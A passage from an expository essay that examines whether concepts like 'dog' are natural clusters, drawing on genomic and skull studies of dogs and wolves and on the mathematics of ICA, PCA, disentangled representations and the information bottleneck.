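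Eisenstat faces the same question in his theory of condensation. One version requires a concept to be recoverable from any large enough set of relevant observations. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), he points out that size isn't always a good measure. If we want to know the shape of a region, we learn less from the colours of 100 points crowded together than from those of 100 scattered points. He therefore lets the theorist specify which sets are good enough, but the theory doesn't explain where that specification comes from. He would find it more satisfying if the choice were itself approximately unique.

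There is also the more basic choice of which variables to start from. *Condensation and relevance* notes that condensation and natural latents both begin with a few "given variables" on which the agents already correspond, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Similarly, according to *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, aliens who land on Earth might not arrive with our concepts, and would converge on some of them only if their senses pick up some of the same data. Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that hidden concepts can be identified without assumptions about their form, as long as the classes are diverse enough.

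### Bending and mixing the features

A natural latent stays the same under any invertible change within one part of the features, however sharply the change bends the axes, because the latent's conditions use only probabilities. For example, if Alice replaces every weight in her half of the features with its percentile, she can still recover whatever she could recover before. But being able to swap one list of features for another doesn't mean that the cluster survives every change of axes.

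If a change of axes mixes the two parts, membership can stop being a natural latent. Suppose we have 128 independent features, each separating dogs from non-dogs by half a standard deviation, and we split them into two sets of 64. Either set alone identifies dogs with an error of 2.3%, so membership is approximately a natural latent. If we then rotate the axes so that one points directly from the average non-dog to the average dog, the two classes are 5.7 standard deviations apart on that axis and have identical distributions on the other 127. One set will then contain no information about which animals are dogs, however we split the new axes.

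K-means still finds the same clusters after this rotation, but the premise that there are many separate ways to recognise a dog is true only on the first set of axes. Wentworth's argument therefore can't justify the axes without already assuming a particular way of dividing the features.

Nonlinear transformations that mix all the features can do even more damage. The Rosenblatt transformation, which merged the cats and dogs into one round cluster, makes all the new features independent, so the two parts share no information and the only natural latent is a constant.

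The best reply is that some divisions are physical. The axis that combines all 128 features mixes barks, fur and genes, and nobody could measure it in one place. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the two parts as separated in space or time, although their mathematics doesn't require it. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth argued for focusing on distance because things in our universe directly affect only what is nearby. Information must therefore pass through many steps to travel far, and noise wipes out most of it. Only the information that each step preserves almost perfectly survives over long distances. He expects natural concepts to come mostly from this small remainder.

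This gives a reason, independent of any prior knowledge of dogs, to prefer some axes over others. But the result concerns the limit of large distances, and a dog's skull is only centimetres from its fur. Wentworth also said the mathematics didn't yet address which kinds of agents would converge on the same concepts.

### Single atoms and whole dogs

If we divide a dog by location, we have to decide how large the parts should be. A reader commenting on Wentworth's 2024 post pointed out that we can learn almost nothing from a single atom about whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant, because the information is in the arrangement of many atoms. We could identify the animal from a large enough piece or a fragment of DNA, but not from most tiny pieces. The reader also imagined a precisely built nanomachine in which we couldn't work out what the whole machine was doing from any small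 part. One appendage could be in the same position whether the machine was travelling or extracting resources.

Wentworth agreed that requiring every part to reveal the concept is too strict for most everyday concepts. The weaker condition, which allows us to drop any one part, is too loose, since we could lose far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. He would like a condition in between. Roughly, if most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise a dog, then the atoms should be approximately independent, in some suitable sense, once we know it is a dog.

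Being able to recognise a fact from small samples of the parts doesn't guarantee that the parts are independent once we know the fact. Suppose we toss two coins and want to know whether they match. We can't learn this from either coin alone, but we can from both together. If we learn that they match, the coins still aren't independent, because one determines the other. We can encode a fact across many parts in a similar way, so that any 2% of them reveal it but we learn nothing about it from any single part. The parts still depend on one another after we learn the fact.

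Such constructions need each part to hold far more information than an atom plausibly could. Wentworth suggested that a reasonable limit on the information in each part might therefore make the condition work, but he didn't prove it. The reader preferred to define molecules from atoms and larger structures from molecules, so that each level would supply the parts for the next, but admitted that this didn't quite work either.

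## Do genes, looks and behaviour pick out the same dogs?

Wentworth claims that people who cluster animals by genome and people who cluster them by face, fur and bark would both find the dog cluster. Biologists have collected much of the evidence needed to check this, mostly while studying when and where people domesticated dogs. Wolves are the hardest animals to separate from dogs, because dogs descend from wolves and the two can still interbreed.

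### Sorting dogs from wolves by genome

In *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) compared eight newly sequenced animals with 139 published genomes from ancient dogs and wolves and 276 genomes from modern ones. They used two methods that don't use the labels "dog" and "wolf". Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the animals' DNA varies most, then the next, and so on. ADMIXTURE, a clustering program, treats each animal's DNA as a mixture from a chosen number of source populations.

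When set to two ancestral sources, ADMIXTURE separated dogs from wolves. Six of the eight new animals grouped with the dogs, including one from Pınarbaşı in Türkiye that lived about 15,800 years ago and one from Gough's Cave in the UK that lived about 14,300 years ago. The same deposit at Gough's Cave also contained a wolf of about the same age.

The dog cluster doesn't seem to depend on the researchers' choice of two clusters. *Beyond population size*, a study of dogs and three wolf populations (Italian, Scandinavian and American), tested every number of clusters from two to seven, and four fitted best. With four, each wolf population in this sample had its own cluster, while the dogs stayed together in one. The main direction of variation, which accounted for 41% of the total, still separated dogs from wolves.

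*Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for telling dogs from wolves, designed to work on badly decayed bones. The test measures how much genetic drift each animal shared with a basenji, a living African breed. Drift is random change in how common gene variants are, and animals share it when their ancestors belonged to the same population. The test clearly separated known dogs from known wolves, and it classified 141 of 216 remains.

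It needed only about 500 of the 486,547 variants the team had targeted, roughly one in a thousand. This is good evidence for part of Wentworth's argument, since a small sample of the genome is enough to recognise a dog.

But the test also relies on a particular definition of "dog". Bergström and colleagues use the word only for the known lineage, so an animal counts as a dog only if it belongs to that lineage, however much it resembles one. They point out that if people had independently domesticated other wolves, those animals would count as wolves.

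By that standard, dingoes are dogs, although they live wild in Australia. Their ancestry fits the same eastern wolf source as the ancestry of dogs in Siberia and East Asia. *Ancient East Asian dog lineage* reports that dingoes and New Guinea singing dogs also have 6.4% to 8.5% ancestry from the Japanese wolf, but this doesn't move them out of the dog group.

### Dogs with some wolf ancestry

If dogs and wolves had kept interbreeding freely, there would be no gap between their clusters. The American Museum of Natural History's *From Shiloh Shepherds to Chihuahuas* describes a 2025 study in which a team led by Audrey Lin looked for traces of interbreeding in more than 2,700 genomes. Almost two-thirds of the breed dogs had some wolf ancestry from crosses about 1,000 generations ago, and so did all the village dogs, which roam freely and live near people.

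| Dogs | Estimated wolf ancestry |
|---|---|
| Czechoslovakian and Saarloos wolfdogs | 23–40% |
| Great Anglo-French tricolour hound | 4.7–5.7% |
| Tamaskan | 3.7% |
| Shiloh shepherd | 2.7% |
| Chihuahua | 0.2% |
| St Bernard, bullmastiff, Neapolitan mastiff | None detected |

Breeders created the two wolfdogs by crossing dogs with wolves. Among the other breeds, even those with the most wolf ancestry are about 95% dog. Breeders selected the Tamaskan for a wolf-like appearance, so someone grouping animals by looks might put it with the wolves, but its genome is over 96% dog.

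Occasional crosses don't fill the gap between dogs and wolves. The offspring of a dog and a wolf is half wolf, but if its descendants keep mating with ordinary dogs, the wolf share halves on average in each generation and is about 1.6% after five more generations. Animals with similar shares of dog and wolf ancestry are therefore rare unless crosses are frequent or somebody breeds for them.

Genes have also moved from dogs into wolves. In *Widespread, long‐term admixture between grey wolves and domestic dogs across Eurasia*, a program found two clusters, wolves and dogs, but only 25 of 108 wolves had no small blocks of dog DNA. With a few exceptions, each wolf's dog ancestry averaged less than 5%. The clusters are real, but a definition of "wolf" that allowed no dog ancestry would exclude most of these wolves.

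The percentages depend on the method. *Global Phylogeographic and Admixture Patterns in Grey Wolves* gives 18–33% wolf ancestry for Saarloos wolfdogs, which overlaps Lin's range for the two wolfdog breeds, but only 11–12% for Czechoslovakian wolfdogs, well below that range. In *Whole‐genome analyses provide no evidence for dog introgression in Fennoscandian wolf populations*, researchers checked their method on animals with one dog parent and one wolf parent. Such an animal has one dog copy and one wolf copy of every chromosome, yet the program assigned both copies to the same species in about 4% to 5% of the genome. An error of that size would hardly matter for a wolfdog, but it would make a figure as small as the chihuahua's 0.2% unreliable.

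### Skulls and jaws

Anatomy separates modern dogs from modern wolves almost as well as DNA does. Drake, Coquerelle and Colombeau (2015), in *3D morphometric analysis of fossil canid skulls contradicts the suggested domestication*, described skulls by the three-dimensional positions of landmarks on the bone and correctly classified 96% of modern skulls. In a later study, *Three-Dimensional Geometric Morphometric Analysis of Fossil Canid Mandibles and Skulls*, Drake, Coquerelle and colleagues correctly classified 99.5% of modern jaws.

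The jaw method failed on older animals. At Ust'-Polui, a site in the Russian Arctic that people occupied from 250 BCE to 150 CE, it identified only 4 of 26 jaws as dogs'. At Ivolgin, an Iron Age site, it identified none of 20. But all the skulls that Drake and colleagues analysed from the same two sites fell within the range of dogs and well away from wolves. If the jaws also came from dogs, as the skulls suggest, the method missed 42 of 46. Modern dogs' jaws apparently differ from wolves' in ways that these older dogs' jaws didn't.

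The disagreement is larger for the earliest dogs. *The emergence and diversification of dog morphology* (Evin 2025) analysed 643 dog and wolf skulls from the past 50,000 years. A distinctive dog shape first appears about 11,000 years ago, in skulls from Veretye in Russia. According to The Jerusalem Post, none of the 17 older specimens that the team re-examined counted as a dog. Yet the dog from Pınarbaşı lived almost 5,000 years before the Veretye dogs. Someone who clustered the animals of that time by skull shape might well have found no dogs.

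Other measurements have produced the opposite error. Galeta (2020), in *Morphological evidence for early dog domestication in the European Pleistocene*, took five skull measurements from 96 animals, including eight suspected dogs from the Old Stone Age (Palaeolithic). A program correctly distinguished seven of the eight from the other groups using the raw measurements, and all eight when the measurements were adjusted for size. Galeta concluded that the eight might be a distinct group with early signs of domestication.

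But Marsh and colleagues report that several of the best-known candidates of this kind, from Goyet in Belgium, Předmostí in Czechia, the Altai Mountains and Eliseevichi in Russia, belonged to wolf populations that have since died out, so a group can be distinct in shape without being dogs. Drake's team had already classified the Goyet and Eliseevichi skulls as wolves in 2015, using more detailed measurements than the studies that classified them as dogs, and the genomes match that result.

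Archaeologists have also correctly recognised early dogs from bones alone. At Kesslerloch in Switzerland, Bergström and colleagues found 62 remains with wolf ancestry and one with dog ancestry. Archaeologists had already proposed from its shape that this one, about 14,200 years old, was a dog.

### Tame wolves and wild dogs

Behaviour is harder to check because bones give only indirect evidence of it. A canid in a human grave at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany had survived illnesses that would have killed it without long human care, so it probably lived as a pet or companion. Its maternally inherited mitochondrial DNA also places it with the early dogs. Researchers took a small 13,700-year-old animal from Goyet for a dog too. Its bones had red stains and marks of human handling, but its genome was a wolf's. Bergström and colleagues note that the animal could still have been tame.

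Living wolves can resemble dogs if they are kept in similar conditions. *The canine gut microbiome as a translational model for human health* describes a small study in which the gut microbes of captive wolves were more like those of dogs than those of wild wolves. Clustering by gut microbes might therefore group captive wolves with dogs. Gut microbes depend on diet and surroundings, so they partly reflect whether people feed the animal.

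None of these researchers clustered a mixed group of living dogs and wolves by bark or behaviour without labels. That half of Wentworth's example is still plausible, but it has been tested much less than the half about genomes.

### Breeds

Breeds differ enormously in appearance. According to *You talkin' to me?*, a Great Dane weighs about 30 times as much as a chihuahua. Breeders allow a dog to mate only within its own breed, which keeps each breed fairly uniform and makes it genetically distinct. In *Genetic Structure of the Purebred Domestic Dog*, Parker and colleagues (2004) studied 85 breeds and found that differences between them accounted for about 30% of the genetic variation. They could assign 99% of dogs to the correct breed from DNA.

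Behaviour matches breed much less closely. *Ancestry-Inclusive Dog Genomics Challenges Popular Breed Stereotypes* (Morrill et al., 2022) surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, about half of them purebred, and sequenced the DNA of 2,155 dogs. Breed explained only 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs. Breed helped somewhat to predict how readily a dog follows commands, but hardly helped to predict how easily something frightening or uncomfortable provokes the dog.

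Suppose a behaviour score has a standard deviation of 1 across all dogs. If breed explains 9% of the variance, knowing a dog's breed reduces the typical error in predicting its score only to √0.91 ≈ 0.95. The average scores of two breeds typically differ by about 0.44 of the standard deviation within a breed, so if we used a dog's score to guess which of the two it belonged to, we would be wrong about 41% of the time. With 14 independent behaviours of this kind, we would still be wrong about 20% of the time, even though we were choosing between only two of the hundreds of breeds.

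The averages can still be reliably different. If we average the scores of 100 dogs from each breed, individual differences mostly cancel, and about 91% of the remaining variation comes from real differences between breeds. This helps to explain how breed stereotypes can hold for averages and fail for individuals. It also makes it less surprising that *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding* cites a mean heritability of 0.51 for 14 behavioural traits, because that figure comes from comparisons among breeds. (Heritability is the share of variation that goes with genetic differences.)

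*Natural Born Detourers* reports a difference linked to breed ancestry in how well dogs learn from others to get around an obstacle. So it goes too far to conclude from Morrill's results that breeds have almost no inherited behaviour of their own, as many readers did, according to the paper.

Behaviour may also divide dogs in ways that don't match breed. *Differences in Trait Impulsivity Indicate Diversification of Dog Breeds* compared 716 Border Collies with 445 Labradors. Impulsivity differed less between the two breeds than between the show and working lines within them, although all the differences were small. If dogs do form impulsive and restrained clusters, those clusters may depend more on a dog's job than on its breed.

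Wentworth's claim is therefore weaker for "Labrador" than for "dog". Someone who knows that an animal is a Labrador can predict its size, coat and DNA quite well, but not its temperament.

### Animals that already had labels

In nearly all these studies, someone had labelled the animals as dogs or wolves before the researchers measured them. This matters most for the work on bones. Drake's jaw program learned from labelled examples which differences to look for, so its 99.5% result shows that such differences exist, but not that anyone would find them without labels. The jaws varied most in size, but dogs and wolves overlapped on that axis and separated only on the second and third. A program without labels might have divided the jaws into large and small.

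The genetic evidence is less vulnerable, because ADMIXTURE and principal component analysis don't use the labels. People assigned those labels by looks, pedigree or where the animal lived, so when the genetic clusters match them, two different kinds of evidence agree. The clusters and labels don't match for every animal. *Global Phylogeographic and Admixture Patterns in Grey Wolves* includes five wild animals that researchers had sampled as wolves but that had only 35% to 73% wolf ancestry.

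The choice of animals can still make the clusters look cleaner or messier than they are. A study that leaves out strays and suspected hybrids will show a wider gap between dogs and wolves. In *Whole‐Genome Data to Investigate Recent and Historical Dog Introgression Patterns*, all three newly sequenced Italian wolves had a black coat or an extra claw that suggested dog ancestry, so hybrids were probably overrepresented. The samples also consist almost entirely of dogs and wolves, which favours a split between the two. If a researcher added thousands of cats and asked for two clusters, dogs and wolves would probably share one.

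Breed labels help create the clusters they describe. *Origins of the Domestic Dog and the Rich Potential for Gene Mapping* notes that researchers comparing breeds needn't measure every purebred dog, because any dog from a purebred population will have the traits that define its breed. Breeders select for those traits and mate similar dogs, so they are partly responsible for the agreement between a breed's looks and its DNA. Dogs and wolves, by contrast, have stayed mostly separate without anyone having to keep a register.

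## Can the axes be found from the data alone?

The biologists who compared dogs with wolves had already decided to measure DNA, skulls or behaviour. A child starts with only light and sound, and has to arrive at features such as fur and barking before dogs can form a cluster. If the raw data determined those features, nobody would have to choose the axes.

### From camera pixels to features

Zack Davis, who writes about categories and language, put this problem to Wentworth in the comments under his own 2021 essay, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*. He imagined an AI that receives ten pairs of numbers, such as (6.94, 3.96), which he had generated from a bell-shaped cloud centred at (2, −1) with standard deviations of 4 and 3. Ten pairs are too few to show the cloud clearly, since their average is about (0.85, 0.58). Davis could see how the AI might notice that the pairs fit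 that cloud and form a concept for it, but not how it would get from a camera's pixels to tidy pairs of numbers.

Wentworth had already called "clusters in thingspace" a metaphor. He wrote that there is no standard thingspace with labelled axes, and that working out which features to use is most of the problem. He thinks the idea behind the metaphor is conditional independence, which is also one of the two conditions for a natural latent. Davis asked whether a learner looks for transformations of the pixels that produce such patterns, and whether it is "that easy".

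"Roughly speaking, yes," Wentworth replied. The learner looks for features that make the pixels independent, then for higher-level features that make those features independent, and so on. In a picture of a black dog, for example, the dog's colour explains why many patches are dark together. One level up, "dog" explains why fur, a muzzle and four legs tend to appear together.

A reader suggested a causal version of Wentworth's theory. When several measurements vary together, they usually have a common cause, so we can assume a hidden variable that affects all of them. A continuous variable gives an axis, and a discrete one gives a set of clusters. Wentworth agreed that his theory could be read this way.

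Davis also got a more doubtful reply, that people probably have many built-in rules about what kinds of features to look for. The example was pi-GAN, an image program whose designers built in the assumption that pictures show three-dimensional scenes. That assumption lets it learn about such scenes from flat pictures, but only when the pictures are particularly suitable.

We can partly settle this disagreement with mathematics, by asking which axes a search for independence would find if it had unlimited data.

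### Bell curves and coins

Suppose there are two hidden features, s₁ and s₂, and we see only their sum and difference, each divided by √2:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

This is the 45-degree change of axes we applied earlier to the four corners. Could someone who sees many pairs of u and v tell that u and v aren't the original features?

If s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, their joint density is

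(1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2) = (1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2)

The two sides are equal because the change of axes preserves the distance from the centre. The right side splits into one factor for u and one for v, so u and v are also independent Gaussians, and no amount of data could distinguish them from s₁ and s₂.

Now suppose that s₁ and s₂ are two fair coins, each worth 1 for heads and −1 for tails.

| s₁ | s₂ | u | v |
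|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Here u is zero exactly when v isn't, so they can't be independent, and a learner has reason to keep turning the axes. Correlation wouldn't reveal this dependence, because the product of u and v is zero in every row, and so their correlation is zero.

Gaussians are a special case because their means, variances and covariances describe them completely. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the problem by counting. With 100 measured features and 100 hidden ones, there are 5,050 variances and covariances, too few to determine the 10,000 unknown numbers in the table describing how the hidden features were mixed. Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by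 a few hidden factors, and call it the indeterminacy of factor rotation.

### Separating mixed signals

Independent component analysis (ICA) generalises the example of the coins. It assumes that the measurements x are a linear mixture of hidden features s:

x = As

Suppose the data x is produced by multiplying a vector of hidden features by an unknown invertible matrix A. If the features are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A, except for the order, sign and scale of the features. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Darmois and Skitovich proved this in the 1950s, and Comon's work made it well known in 1994. Engineers use independent component analysis (ICA) to separate signals that have been recorded on top of one another.

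One way to find the hidden features is to look for directions in which the data look least like a Gaussian, or bell curve. This can work because a sum of independent features is usually closer to Gaussian than the features themselves. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, we can measure the difference from a Gaussian by excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power minus 3 and equals 0 for a Gaussian.

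For the coins, a direction at an angle θ to s₁ scores −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is −2 at 0 degrees, −1.75 at 15, −1.25 at 30 and −1 at 45. A program that turns the axes until the score is as far from zero as possible will recover the original coins. For two Gaussians, every direction scores 0, so the program cannot find the original axes. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) describes the assumption of non-Gaussianity as the fundamental difference between ICA and classical methods.

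ICA can't recover the scale of a feature because doubling the feature and halving its share in the mixture gives the same measurements. The usual convention is to give every feature a variance of 1, which, as we saw, leaves the two groupings of the four corners tied. ICA can find the directions of the rectangle's sides, but someone has to supply their relative weights.

The axes can also depend on whether we require the features to be independent across all animals, as in ICA, or independent once we know whether the animal is a dog, as in a natural latent. In the earlier example, 128 features each separated dogs from other animals by half a standard deviation and were independent within each class. Across all the animals, any two of them have a correlation of about 0.06, because both depend on whether the animal is a dog.

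ICA would therefore reject those features and prefer the rotated axes from the same example, with all the information about dogs on one axis. The combined axis has an excess kurtosis of −1.58, against about −0.007 for each original feature. (ICA can't separate the other 127 from one another, because they are all Gaussian.)

This helps Wentworth, since with enough data a program could find the dog axis without labels. But as we saw, his argument that the cluster is robust doesn't work on these axes. Both kinds of independence seem reasonable, but they give different axes for the same animals.

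### When the mixing can bend

Pixels aren't a linear mixture of an animal's features. If a dog turns its head, some pixels go from dark to light and others from light to dark, and a further turn may change them back. So we should allow x = f(s), where f can be any invertible function. The result for ICA then fails. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that there are infinitely many solutions with independent components unless we assume additional structure.

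*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a way to construct different axes that are also independent. We first transform each independent feature so that its values follow a bell curve, then rotate the axes, and then reverse the first step on each new axis. Suppose weight and barking are independent and recorded as percentiles. An animal at the 90th percentile for weight and the 50th for barking has bell-curve scores of 1.28 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, which puts the animal at about the 82nd percentile on both new axes.

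If we do this to every animal, the new percentiles are as evenly spread and as independent as the old ones, but each depends on both weight and barking. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because we can bend any continuous feature into a Gaussian one. This trick turns independent features into equally independent mixtures of them, whereas the earlier bending flattened clusters into a round heap.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general theorem about machine learning. A disentangled representation is one in which changing a single true feature of a scene, such as the colour of an object, changes a single number. The theorem starts with any two or more independent features z that have a density. There are then infinitely many invertible functions f for which

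- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- every new feature depends on every old one, almost everywhere.

Suppose a program is given only pictures and happens to recover the features z. The same pictures can also be described with f(z) as the true features, and this description produces each picture exactly as often as the first one does. If the program's numbers are disentangled with respect to z, they are completely mixed with respect to f(z), and no one can tell from the pictures which description is right. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data wouldn't help.

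Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods in practice. They trained each method with six different settings, 50 times per setting, on each of seven sets of images whose true features they knew, which gave more than 12,000 models. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the true features. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used in training.

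Good settings didn't transfer well either. When the researchers took the setting that scored best on one data set and reran it on the same data with new random numbers, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. On a different data set, the figure fell to 59.3%. They found no reliable way to recognise a good model without using the true features.

The experiments also tested whether separating the features has a practical benefit. If a child learns "dog" from a few examples because the right features are already in place, programs with better separated features should need fewer examples. The results didn't reliably show this, but few of the programs had separated the features well, so the results aren't strong evidence against the idea.

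The theorem shows that independence among the features can't select the axes if there are no limits on how the features produce the pixels. But it concerns arbitrary data, and real pictures may have structure that a program can use. It also doesn't directly refute Wentworth, because he looks for a hidden variable that makes the pixels independent of one another, while the theorem is about hidden variables that are independent of one another.

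### Assumptions that bring the axes back

Researchers have since found several assumptions that make the hidden features identifiable, meaning the data determine them up to a stated set of changes. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) lists the main kinds as an additional observed variable, limits on the mixing function, and sparsity.

An additional variable can be something as simple as the season. Suppose two independent Gaussian features both have a variance of 1 in summer, but the first has a variance of 4 in winter. The rotated features u and v are independent in summer. In winter, their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they aren't. Only the original axes give independent features in both seasons. (When the mixing can bend, the theorems need more varied conditions than two seasons.)

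Time can play the same role. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) describes results for features that each depend on their own past, or whose behaviour changes over time. A child watching a dog gets this kind of information, which a shuffled pile of photographs doesn't contain. The dog's size stays the same from one second to the next, its position changes smoothly, and its barking starts and stops. But the features must actually be independent given the season or the past.

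Sparsity means each hidden feature affects only some of the measurements. A dog's tail length affects the pixels around its tail, and its ear shape affects those around its ears. An axis for "tail plus ears" would affect both regions, so a learning method that favors fewer connections between features and pixels would reject it. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* extends the idea to Gaussian features, for which independence alone cannot determine the axes. Body size is a harder case because it affects almost everything we could measure.

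*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) limits the mixing function by assuming that small changes in different hidden features always move the measurements in perpendicular directions. This leaves only a single rotation undetermined, and it is the same everywhere. The usual ICA conditions, that the features are independent and at most one is Gaussian, then fix that rotation.

However, whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the units of measurement. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if we double the second coordinate, they become (1, 2) and (1, −2), which aren't. Assuming that directions are perpendicular is therefore more natural for pixels, which all measure brightness, than for a list that combines kilograms, centimetres and numbers of barks. So we would still need a metric on the measurements to find the axes of the features.

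### Axes ranked by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA), which the genetic studies used, relies on variance instead of independence. If S is the table of variances and covariances, the variance along a direction w of length 1 is wᵀSw. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ranked by their variance, that satisfy

Sw = λw

where λ is the variance in that direction.

PCA can find the axes, except for their signs, if the variances along them all differ. Davis's pairs of numbers have variances of 16 and 9, so if someone rotated the cloud, PCA could find the original axes again from enough points. But if Davis had reported the first number in units a third larger, its standard deviation would have been 3 instead of 4. The cloud would then be round, and every pair of perpendicular axes would be equally good.

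*σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) illustrates the difference between variance and independence with four clouds of points: a rectangle and a square, which have straight edges, and an ellipse and a circle, which are Gaussian. To find independent axes, we first rescale the data to equal variances.

| Shape | Does variance fix the axes? | Does independence fix the axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Yes | Yes |
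| Ellipse | Yes | No |
| Square | No | Yes |
| Circle | No | No |

Kanavati and colleagues propose a method that ranks the axes by variance and uses independence to separate those with equal variances, but it still can't find axes for the circle.

They also point out that two variances measured from real data are almost never exactly equal, so a program may return the same axes every time it runs, even where the underlying variances are equal and the axes are arbitrary. Like the repeatable cut through the stretched heap, such axes needn't mean anything.

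PCA depends heavily on units. If we measure an animal's weight in grams instead of kilograms, the variance of weight becomes a million times larger, and the first component will be almost entirely weight. PCA also assumes that the axes we want are perpendicular. ICA has neither limitation, but it has to assume that the features aren't Gaussian.

### Typical dogs and important features

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) describes the same circularity that the reader of *Natural Latents* described between a category's members and its relevant features. It shows how a simple neural network gets around this circularity by learning both at once.

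The network learns to predict the properties of an item, such as "can fly" for a canary. It multiplies the input by one table of weights to get the activity of a hidden layer, and multiplies that by another table to get its predictions. After each example, training adjusts both tables slightly to reduce the squared error. What the network ends up learning depends on pairs of lists. One list gives a typicality vᵢ for each item, and the other gives an importance uₘ for each feature. If oₘᵢ is the value of feature m for item i, then

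Typicality: vᵢ = (1/s) Σₘ uₘ oₘᵢ

Importance: uₘ = (1/s) Σᵢ vᵢ oₘᵢ

Here s is the strength of the distinction. (The original equations also contain the number of examples, which we have absorbed into s.) An item is typical if it has the important features, and a feature is important if typical items have it. The list of importances is also the prototype, because it is an average of the items weighted by their typicality. Mathematicians call the solutions singular vectors, which are closely related to principal components.

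Suppose a poodle and a terrier both bark and fetch, a basenji fetches but doesn't bark, and two cats only purr. We can solve the equations for the dogs by starting with a guess, as we did for k-means. If barking and fetching both start with an importance of 1, the typicalities of the three dogs are 2, 2 and 1. The importance of barking is then 2 + 2 = 4, and the importance of fetching is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Another round gives typicalities of 9, 9 and 5, and importances of 18 and 23.

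The numbers grow, but their ratios settle, and dividing by s stops the growth. Fetching ends up 1.28 times as important as barking, and the basenji 0.56 times as typical as the other dogs. If we also give purring some importance at the start, that importance fades as we repeat the steps, because the group of cats is weaker. The network still learns the cats as a separate distinction, but more slowly. In general, the stronger a distinction is, the sooner the network learns it, which is why it separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

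The equations have several solutions, one for each distinction, but they are isolated as long as the strengths differ. If two strengths are equal, we get the same problem as with equal variances. Suppose there are only two dogs, which bark, and two cats, which purr. The network could have one axis for dogs and another for cats. It could also have one axis for "barks or purrs", on which all four animals score the same, and another for "barks rather than purrs", on which the dogs are positive and the cats negative. Both pairs of axes satisfy the equations, and so does any rotation in between.

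Even when the strengths differ, the data fix the hidden layer only up to a rotation, which depends on the random initial weights. Two networks trained on the same items can therefore have the same distances between dogs and cats even though no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

Saxe and colleagues also work out when the network can find a category at all. Suppose a category has K₀ items and K_f typical features, in a world with N₀ items and N_f features. A typical feature occurs in a member with probability p, and any other combination of item and feature occurs with probability q. The coherence of the category is

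C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K₀K_f / √(N₀N_f)

The network learns the category only if its coherence C is above 1, and learns it better as C increases. For example, with 1,000 items, 1,600 features, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items with 40 typical features then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can find it without labels. If the category has only 30 items, its coherence is 0.95 and the network can't find it.

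This explains why "dog" would be easier to learn than "red things that can't swim", whose members share few other features. In the theory, the environment alone fixes the feature weights, but the list of features is taken as given. If we extend the list in the example from 1,600 features to 6,400 by adding irrelevant ones, the coherence of the 40 items falls from 1.26 to 0.63, and the category disappears. The typicality results also hold only for data generated by a branching tree, where each solution corresponds to one distinction between categories. Real animals may not fit that pattern neatly.

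### Choosing something to predict

Another approach replaces the choice of axes with the choice of something to predict. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 1999 as the information bottleneck. Let X be the animal, Y the thing we want to predict about it, and T the cluster we put it in. The method looks for clusters that minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

I(X;T) is the amount of information that the cluster keeps about which animal it was, and I(T;Y) is the amount it gives us about Y. The number β says how much a bit of prediction is worth compared with a bit of memory. The best clusters have to satisfy three equations:

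Membership: p(t|x) = [p(t)/Z(x)] exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Share: p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

Prototype: p(y|t) = [1/p(t)] Σₓ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x)

Z(x) makes each animal's memberships add up to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse we would predict Y if we used the prototype's predictions in place of the animal's own. The equations closely resemble those for a mixture of Gaussians. Animals belong to clusters whose predictions of Y are similar to their own, and a cluster's prototype is the average of its members' predictions.

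Suppose a poodle barks at a visitor 90% of the time, a terrier 80%, a Persian cat 20% and a Siamese cat 10%, counting bark-like noises from the cats as barks. If the dogs form one cluster and the cats another, the prototypes are 85% and 15%. The poodle's divergence is 0.016 bits from the dogs' prototype and 2.02 bits from the cats', so it fits the dog cluster much better.

We didn't have to choose a metric here, because the divergence follows from the goal of keeping information about Y. Davis compared using squared distance to choosing a base for logarithms. He suspected that a deeper theorem would show that the choice of closeness measure is arbitrary, and the bottleneck partly fits that suspicion. Its equations depend on an animal's features only through the probabilities of Y given those features, so the clusters stay the same if we rotate the features or replace the animal's weight with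 its percentile.

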